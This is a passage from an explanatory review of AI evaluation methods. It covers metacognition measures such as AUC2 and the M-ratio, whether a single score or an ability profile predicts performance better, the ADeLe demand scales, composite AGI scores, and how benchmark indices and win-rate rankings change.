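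Li and colleagues also report that the best people outperformed the models. This comparison favours people because it uses the best of more than 20 students in each game, chosen after the fact, but the average of each model's three series. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 5 had a peak score of 74.5 and a gain of 21.3 with the software used for the table, but 81.8 and 27.1 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

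The study's controls are its greatest strength. A system's scores might rise by chance, so the researchers erased its memory between attempts. Claude Opus 5's gain was then −5.1, compared with 11.4 when it kept a record of earlier attempts. A system might also memorise a winning series of moves without learning the rules, so they changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the rules. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.9 to 2.2, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 4.1 to 3.5. Some systems kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed.

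Familiar names can also give away a rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), another set of text games, controls for this by replacing every name with a meaningless syllable.

Even a learning curve can combine the skill of discovering the rules with the skill of using them. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) separated these skills by comparing eight models with 32 people on video games that showed objects only as coloured squares. Most models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. For later wins on the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after they had described a shorter one. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the actions for exploring and executing together, so its score would not show this difference.

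People solved 75% of the levels and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, but the conditions were not equal. People had one minute per level, while the models had a step limit and received general hints about how such games work.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. But in a game that required trying many combinations of objects, a quarter of people tested them systematically and did well, while 40% solved fewer than two of the four levels.

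A metric of learning should not simply track first-attempt scores. It should also predict how fast systems learn quite different skills, as should ARC-AGI-3. Otherwise it would be valid only for games, if at all.

### Metacognition

The part of metacognition that researchers measure most often is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers and then rate their confidence. Sensitivity differs from calibration, which is whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

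Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 90% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| B | 50% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but it has the same confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to find the wrong ones. System B is less well calibrated. It is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and 20% of the time when its confidence is 50%. But a user who checks B's 20 least confident answers will find 16 of its 20 errors, while a user who checks 20 of A's answers will find four on average. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a similar example and concludes that the standard calibration score ranks the wrong model higher.

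AUC2, a common measure of sensitivity, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.875 for B.

The comparison is fair because both systems have the same accuracy. AUC2 rises on easier tasks even if self-knowledge stays the same, because right answers feel more obviously right. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone who perfectly uses the available evidence has an AUC2 of about 0.66 when they get 69% of answers right, and about 0.80 when they get 84% right. Accuracy is therefore the main alternative explanation for a high AUC2.

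To remove its effect, psychologists first measure how well someone does the task itself. Suppose the task is to say whether a word is missing from a sentence. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the person correctly calls altered, the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that they wrongly call altered, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations. With rates of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 2. Researchers then calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio of the two is 0.75, which means that the ratings used only part of the available information. This ratio is called the M-ratio.

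*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. Each model did at least 10,000 trials of each task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative, but no model used all the available information.

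Adjusting for accuracy changed some conclusions. Across the nine model–task combinations, AUC2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely reflected how easy each task was for the model. In one comparison between different tasks, DeepSeek had a higher AUC2 than Mistral but a lower M-ratio.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested the M-ratio and 16 other measures on data from people by lowering the confidence ratings of some right answers and raising those of some wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should. The M-ratio also changed little with task difficulty, but its reliability from day to day was only 0.42, even when each estimate used 400 trials. It is therefore better for comparing conditions within an experiment than for ranking people.

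The M-ratio also requires a choice between two answers, which open-ended questions don't offer. For these, Cacioli calculates the fraction by which knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. In the example above, the fraction is 0 for A and 0.48 for B. Cacioli tested four small models on one set of trivia questions and found fractions from 0.15 to 0.30. Ranking the models by this fraction, but not by accuracy, gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy each gained from declining the questions it was least confident about. With only four models, this is encouraging but weak evidence.

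An earlier version of the same study shows how a scoring error can undermine a metric. The automatic scorer often missed correct answers that were part of a longer sentence. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers but 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the error, Mistral fell from first place to third, and an apparently perfect inverse relation between accuracy and metacognition weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

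A model could also predict its errors without monitoring itself, for example by being less confident about long or obscure questions. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models monitor themselves. One test would be to ask a second model of similar ability to predict the first one's errors from the questions alone. If its predictions were as good as the first model's own confidence, the score would measure how well models recognise hard questions and would not be a valid measure of self-knowledge.

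A valid score should also be similar across tasks and unrelated to average confidence. Mistral's M-ratio varied by up to 0.20 between tasks, but the other two models' M-ratios did not differ significantly between tasks. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* reports that, in people, whether M-ratios correlate across domains depends on the kind of task.

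### Progress in validating each metric

The last column lists steps that none of these studies has completed for people or AI systems.

| Metric | Checked in people | Checked in AI systems | Checked in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Long-standing use of the picture test; small pilot of the text version | Effects of answer format and of turning reasoning off; correlations in ten or fewer models | Whether the picture and text versions measure the same ability |
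| Working memory | Repeatability of the box test; effect of showing earlier moves | Effect of interference with text length held constant; internal causes of errors in smaller models | Whether the box test with earlier moves in view agrees with other tests of manipulation |
| Learning from experience | Learning curves on new games | Learning curves; effects of erasing memory and changing the surface of a game | Whether fast learning in games predicts fast learning of other skills |
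| Metacognition | Response to corrupted ratings; effect of task difficulty; stability over days | Separation from accuracy in three models; link with gains from declining questions in four | Whether confidence reflects self-monitoring or visible signs of difficulty |

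## Does one number or a profile predict better?

People who hire staff or buy AI models mainly want to know how well a score predicts performance. In 1963 the psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed judging a new test by its incremental validity, which is how much it improves prediction beyond what an existing measure gives. By this standard, if one number predicts as well as a profile of separate scores, the profile needs some other justification.

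### What general ability predicts in people

General ability predicts school results well. *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children. A general factor from ability tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from exam results at 16. The ability factor accounted for about 59% of the variation in mathematics results but only 18% in art and design.

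The standard estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance used to be 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put it at 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that general ability would account for, which falls from 26% to about 10%.

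The two estimates differ mainly in a statistical correction. Employers see the performance only of people they hired. If they hired by test score, the employees' scores vary less than the applicants' did, which lowers the correlation. For example, if the correlation among employees is 0.30 and their scores are two-thirds as spread out as the applicants', the usual formula gives a correlation of 0.43 for all applicants. Sackett and colleagues objected that earlier reviews had applied large corrections of this kind to studies of existing employees, whom nobody had selected with the test. In a 2023 reply, In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth defended correcting such studies, so the true figure may be above 0.31. On the revised figures, structured interviews (0.42) predict job performance better than general ability does.

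### What specific abilities add

Specific abilities usually add little to a prediction once general ability is known. Ree, Earles and Teachout (1994), in *Predicting Job Performance*, studied US Air Force recruits in seven jobs. Adding specific abilities to general ability raised the correlation with job performance by only about 0.02 on average.

By contrast, Lang, Kersting and colleagues (2010) found in *General Mental Ability, Narrower Cognitive Abilities, and Job Performance* that general ability was not always the most important predictor of job performance. They attributed to it between 10.9% and 28.6% of the variation in performance that all the abilities together explained.

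The disagreement is largely about who gets credit for overlap. Suppose job performance correlates at 0.30 with general ability and at 0.28 with verbal ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.8. Together they explain 9.4% of the variation in performance, which splits as follows:

- 1.6 points that only general ability explains
- 0.4 points that only verbal ability explains
- 7.4 points that either could explain

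In an incremental validity analysis, the overlap, meaning the variance that both abilities can explain, is attributed to whichever ability the researcher enters first. If that is general ability, it explains 9.0% of the variance and verbal ability adds 0.4 percentage points. Methods like the one Lang and colleagues used divide the overlap between the abilities. Averaging over both orders of entry attributes 56% of the explained variance to general ability and 44% to verbal ability, and adding other specific abilities to the analysis would reduce the general share further. The two abilities together explain 9.4% of the variance under either approach, so an employer who already has the general score would gain only 0.4 points from the verbal one.

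Profiles are more useful for predicting what kind of work someone will do well. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 people who had shown exceptional ability by age 13. By middle age, those who had been relatively stronger in mathematics tended to have succeeded in science and technology, while those who had been relatively stronger in verbal ability tended to have succeeded in the humanities. A total score would not have distinguished between the two groups.

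### Twelve AI benchmarks and one dominant factor

Zhu (2026) asked the same question about AI models in *One Capability or Many?*, using data from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Four "economic" benchmarks were meant to resemble paid work, such as professional assignments, banking procedures and computer tasks. The other eight covered subjects such as science, coding and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

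Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data. The evidence is file timestamps, which are weaker than a public registration, but Zhu reports that two of the four hypotheses failed.

The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in the scores. Its size is 9.53, on a scale where a single benchmark counts as 1, and the second component's is 0.91. Zhu had chosen parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. It retains only the first, because random data of the same shape would often produce a second component of up to 1.57. The economic benchmarks therefore do not form a separate factor.

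Models' scores on the dominant factor also track release date, which accounts for about half of their variation (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first of three factors accounted for 59.6% of the shared variation, down from 74.5%. This fall of 14.9 points just missed the planned threshold of 15, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true change could be zero. The adjustment also removes some real progress, since newer models are better.

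When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one. A test of general knowledge and a second set of computer tasks that Zhu had not classed as economic also loaded most strongly on that factor, so even it is not specifically economic.

### Predicting a missing benchmark

In the second test, Zhu removed one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. Each round, Zhu re-estimated the factors without the models whose scores were being predicted, so no information about them could leak in.

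| Information used | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.459 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.771 |
| First factor only | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 0.800 |

Three factors predicted better than the average, leaving 19.2% of the variation unexplained instead of 22.9%. They reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. Squared error also fell by an average of 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

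The very low figure for the first factor does not mean that general capability predicts badly, because the scoring method appears to remove much of what the three correlated factors share. The comparison also lacks a score from a one-factor model, which would give more weight to the benchmarks that best reflect general capability, so some of the three factors' advantage over a plain average could come from better weights rather than extra dimensions.

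The advantage also depends on the prediction method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs. A similar linear method gave almost the same improvement. Two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by yes-or-no splits, did worse with the three factors than with the average. Their squared errors rose by 0.23 and 0.18, several times the improvement under the linear methods. The linear results are more trustworthy because those methods predicted better from both the average and the three factors. With only 96 cases, the trees probably had too little data to use three inputs well, so a profile can produce worse predictions even when it contains more information.

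Earlier comparisons of profiles with single numbers had mixed results. Kearns's three capabilities had only an uncertain advantage on tasks left out of the analysis, while four axes clearly predicted better than one in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index.

### How both verdicts can be right

A second dimension can improve predictions even if it is too small for a factor rule to keep. If twelve benchmarks fall into three groups of four, with correlations of 0.85 within groups and 0.77 between them, the first dimension has an eigenvalue of 9.71 and the next two have 0.47 each. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both keep only the first.

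Suppose a researcher predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven predicts 77% of the variation. Giving the three benchmarks in the same group as the target about eight times as much weight each as the other eight raises this to 81%. The gain in this invented example is almost the same as the one Zhu found, although the groups barely show up in the factor analysis.

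The factor rule is used to decide whether the economic benchmarks differ enough from the rest, given the sample size, to count as a separate dimension. The prediction test checks whether one set of weights is best for every target. Zhu recommends that benchmark developers run both tests and state which one supports any claim of validity. This would stop people from treating a failure to find a separate factor as proof that the separate scores are useless.

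Neither test shows that the economic benchmarks predict real work, because every target was another score on the same leaderboard. The predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three. Zhu did not leave out all four at once, which would have tested more directly whether the academic benchmarks already contain the same information.

### Rating what each question demands

A model's average score is the same whether the next question is easy or hard, so researchers can't use it alone to predict which questions the model will get right. They also need information about each question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides this information through ADeLe, the 18 scales that Romero and colleagues anchored to human results.

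Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. Each level of each scale has a written description and three examples. GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

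Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same abilities. The model's average level (2.25) is higher than the average required level (1.25), which suggests that it will answer correctly. But the profile suggests that it will fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2.

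Zhou and colleagues extracted profiles for 15 models in three steps:

1. For each ability, they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher level. A question that needed level 2 logic and level 5 medical knowledge would not count towards logic.
2. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling curve, assuming that success would reach zero at level 20.
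3. They took the area under the curve as the ability. This is usually close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a level of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

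The profiles showed patterns that an average would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. The result for working out what other people think is less certain because only about 300 questions tested that ability much.

Factor analysis can correctly find only one to three capabilities in models with very uneven abilities, though *ADELE technical blog*, by members of the same team, argues otherwise. If every model were strong in science and weak in spatial reasoning by the same amount, one factor would describe all the differences between models. One number could then rank the models, but predicting which questions they would fail would still require a profile.

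### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model on its past answers and the ratings of the questions. They tested the predictors on new questions from tasks used in training, on new tasks, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The table shows how often a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.50. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

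| Information about the question | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the 19 ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

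The most direct test compares the profile with a single difficulty rating, which GPT-4o gave on a scale from 1 to 5. The profile was clearly better, with a lead of 0.11 on both familiar and new tasks, but the lead fell to about 0.05 on new benchmarks, where the questions came from a different source.

The fine-tuned language model did as well as the profile on familiar tasks but did worse on new benchmarks, probably because it had learned patterns of wording that don't carry over. The profile's probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by 3.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.1 points for the language model.

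The profile predicted less well for models that reason step by step, as almost all leading models now do. On new benchmarks, it scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, about the same as the fine-tuned language model (0.70). Zhou and colleagues think the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Harder questions might restore the profile's advantage, but a new test would be needed to find out.

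Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be the predictor's score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks; the equivalent score on new tasks was 0.85. A score of 0.88 means that the predictor ranked a right answer above a wrong one 88% of the time, not that it predicted 88% of answers correctly.

The readable profile predicts fairly well by itself, but less well than the trained predictor. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that compares a model's 18 abilities with a question's 18 demands, with no further training. Its best version scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the trained predictor on familiar tasks and 0.73 for one trained on a single difficulty rating. A person who compares a model's profile with a task by eye will probably get a result closer to the formula's than to the trained predictor's.

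### Doubts about the scales

The ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o, so they may be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues checked them by having five people rate a sample of questions and agree on a level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead hardly changed the predictions. GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict with DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so this was not simply because it had rated its own test. Using a much smaller model as the rater, with 8 billion parameters, made both the ratings and the predictions worse.

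These checks show that the ratings are repeatable and useful, but not that each scale measures a separate ability. People and language models could share the same mistaken idea of what makes a question require logic.

The scales also overlap. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlate at more than 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. Dropping questions that demand more of another ability doesn't fully separate the abilities, because a question that needs level 4 logic and level 4 knowledge still counts towards both. The ability estimates therefore depend on which questions are in the test.

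Six ratings predicted almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks (0.74 and 0.75), which suggests that most of the ratings add little to prediction. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the six after seeing which were most useful across the same models. The most useful ratings also differed between model families. Logic came second for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models, so a shorter list might omit ratings that are useful for a new family.

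*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the co-authors, argues that the longer list is easier to interpret and requires few resources to use. This is a reasonable argument for using the list to explain failures, but it doesn't show that the additional scales improve prediction.

Unusualness, length and guessability are not cognitive abilities, but predictions based on these three ratings alone scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, slightly more than predictions based on the overall difficulty rating. Predictions based on the other 16 ratings scored 0.83, so the cognitive and knowledge scales do contain useful information. But a study that left out the three simpler features could attribute its predictive accuracy to abilities when predictions based on question length would have been just as accurate.

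### When a profile pays for its cost

A single number is enough for a rough ranking of AI models, especially models released years apart. It also makes sense when there is too little data to estimate separate weights, as the decision trees showed. For people, a general score is usually adequate for choosing among applicants for one job, because specific abilities add little to the prediction.

A profile is more useful than a total for assigning people to different jobs. Suppose Ana scores 70 for verbal ability and 50 for spatial ability, while Ben scores 50 and 70. Their totals are the same, so an employer who sees only the totals can't tell who should edit reports and who should draw plans. If the employer assigns them at random, the average score on the ability each job needs is 60. If the employer uses the profiles to give Ana the editing and Ben the drawing, it is 70. A company that sends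 different questions to different AI models has the same kind of choice.

A profile is also worth considering when the leading models have similar totals, when a task makes unusual demands, or when someone has to decide which answers to check. If the tasks differ only in difficulty, an ability score and a difficulty rating may be enough. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, but a single scale of reasoning could also explain that gap if the second test is harder.

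Most of the compute goes to running a model on the questions, but a shorter set of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same profiles as all 16,108. Rating a new question usually takes less compute than having a model answer it. Training the predictor for one model then took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

Whether a profile is worth the extra cost depends on how often the user will rely on the predictions. If a profile costs $2,000 more than a single score and each error it prevents saves $5, it has to prevent 400 errors to pay for itself. That is 0.4% of the answers for a company that asks 100,000 questions a year, but 40% for one that asks 1,000. The first company could check whether a profile would prevent enough errors by trying both methods on a few thousand of its own questions and counting the errors each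 one catches.

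## What is lost when a profile becomes one score?

Anyone who has measured several abilities separately can still add up the scores, but they have to decide how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

### What makes up for what

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. Its total depends on the rule:

- The ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 81.
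- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, which gives 0.
- The minimum is the lowest score, which is also 0.

The table shows what happens as the tenth score rises and the other nine stay at 90.

| Tenth score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| 50 | 86 | 85 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

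Ten extra points raise the arithmetic mean by the same amount wherever a system gains them. The decathlon works like this, so a good sprint can make up for a bad throw. The minimum suits work that requires every ability, such as flying a plane, where sharp hearing doesn't make up for blindness. The geometric mean lies between the two, but it jumps from 0 to 57 when the tenth score rises from 0 to 1, which could be one lucky guess on a 100-question test.

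The rules for combining scores also require different kinds of scale. The arithmetic mean requires a point to be worth the same on every test. The geometric mean requires a true zero, but doubling every system's memory score would not change the ranking. The minimum doesn't require equal steps, but it does require scores to be comparable across tests, so that one can judge, for example, whether 40 for memory is worse than 50 for reasoning.

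Researchers can partly test which rule suits a particular kind of work. For example, they could compare how well systems with different combinations of memory and reasoning check contracts. If better memory helps all of them equally, adding the scores makes sense. If it mainly helps the systems that already reason well, a rule closer to the geometric mean fits better. The answer might differ for other work.

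### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn a broad profile of an AI system into one number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities based on CHC theory, each worth 10%, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. Of the ten points for reasoning, four are for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. Graders follow descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and can use the best tests available at the time. To test long-term memory storage, a grader might ask about the ending of a story that the system read the day before. The lack of fixed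 questions makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may arrive at different totals.

The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
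| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its total is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that users get round this by putting everything the model needs, such as a whole codebase, into a very long prompt. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

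At least one grade is open to doubt, though it affects only one point of the total. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPT-5 did about as well as a perfect player could expect on an easy text version of that test. The two teams may have used different versions or settings.

The choice of weights affects the total more. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's total to 66%, while doubling those of the three memory abilities would lower it to 50%. The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. Treating long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, as some versions of CHC theory do, would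 raise it to 61%.

The main criticism of the score, which Hendrycks and colleagues make themselves, is that an average can hide a missing ability. A system could score 90% and still have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Penalising gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages that includes all three rules above:

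Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower the value of p, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a coherence score.

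| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.

GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is 16% only because Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence score about 36%. If it had scored 30%, which Fourati imagines for a future model, its coherence score would be about 54%, although its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. The coherence score is therefore most sensitive to scores near zero, where a few lucky or unlucky answers change it most.

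Fourati also applies the strict rule within each ability. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing, for example, comes entirely from speech recognition and voice quality. It scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart, so its weighted geometric mean for auditory processing is only about 1%. For reasoning, the same calculation gives 19% instead of 70%, mainly because of the doubtful zero for adaptation. Full marks for adaptation would raise this reasoning score by 57 points, to 76%, but would raise the AGI score by only one point.

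A strict rule also assumes that every ability on the list is essential. A deaf adult who scored zero for hearing and full marks for everything else would have an arithmetic mean of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%, yet few people would deny that this person has general intelligence. Strictness is easier to justify for memory storage, since a system that learns nothing from one day to the next can't easily take over a long project. One could apply a strict rule to such abilities and an ordinary average to the rest, but would then have to defend the choice of which abilities are essential.

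Fourati supports the coherence score by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are on unrelated scales. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and wants developers to publish both the ordinary average and a coherence measure.

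### When the tests change

A composite score is hard to compare over time if its component tests change, and progress in AI forces them to change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from its Intelligence Index because the test no longer separated the best models. The company had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models.

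Version 5 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) kept four tests, upgraded three, added two and dropped three. The four categories have equal weight, but a single test can count for 5% to 15% of the total. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train models on, now make up 60% of the index.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. In August, Willison (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 53 on the version then in use. Its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 32 on version 5 because the tests had become harder, not because the model had become worse at everything.

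Even the gaps between models are not comparable across versions of the index. The best model with open weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. It had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. But it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a broad exam where the best model scored 68%, and 34% on a test of scientific research where the best model scored 63%. How far open models lag therefore depends on which tests are in the index. To compare two versions, testers need to run the same models on both, so that any change in the gaps comes from the tests.

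Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it puts models released years apart on one scale that "stays consistent over time". Artificial Analysis uses the Progress Index for charts of progress and the Intelligence Index to compare current models. That division is sensible, but the Progress Index is consistent only if its tests keep measuring the same ability. If the older tests mostly measured knowledge and the newer ones measure the ability to complete long projects, the scale would combine two different abilities.

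The choice of weights affects current comparisons too. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but Astra had the highest scores on both science tests. Raising science from a quarter of the index to half would probably have put Astra first. No model led on all nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, health care and finance, each with its own weights.

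### Tasks as voters

One way to avoid arguments about units is to combine rankings instead of scores. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with voting rules in *Vote'n'Rank*, instead of relying on the "unspoken utilitarian principles" behind averaging. Zhang and Hardt (2024) also compare benchmarks to elections in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

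Some benchmarks already rank models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task. In this example, based on one of Zhang and Hardt's, a benchmark ranks models A, B and C on nine tasks, then adds model D.

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie, because each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons. After D joins, B leads with 19 wins out of 27, and A has 16. Yet A and B have not changed order on any task, and A still does better than B on six of the nine. B gains because it beats D on every task, while A loses to D on three.

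Artificial Analysis has a similar problem. One of its tests uses Elo ratings, which come from comparisons between models and can change later. Raschka notes that the company freezes the ratings it uses in the official total.

Comparing models two at a time by majority vote can also fail to produce an overall order. In the original rankings, A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so every model loses to another.

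The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such problems are unavoidable in general. With at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
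- No single voter always decides the result.

The theorem does not apply to averages, because they use scores as well as rankings. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages separately by imagining that random answers replaced some of the correct ones in a task's answer key. If half the key for a yes-or-no task were random, models that had scored 80% and 60% would score 65% and 55%, which halves the gap but keeps their order. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the combination of random answers that would change the final ranking most.

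Across seven benchmarks that use averages, Zhang and Hardt found that rankings were less stable when the tasks disagreed more about which models were best, with a correlation of 0.96 between disagreement and instability. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where disagreement was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, random answers could reverse the order of 54% of pairs of models. On GLUE, an older language benchmark with more similar tasks, disagreement was 0.16 and 11% of pairs changed places. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models instead of random answers, and the correlation was 0.61.

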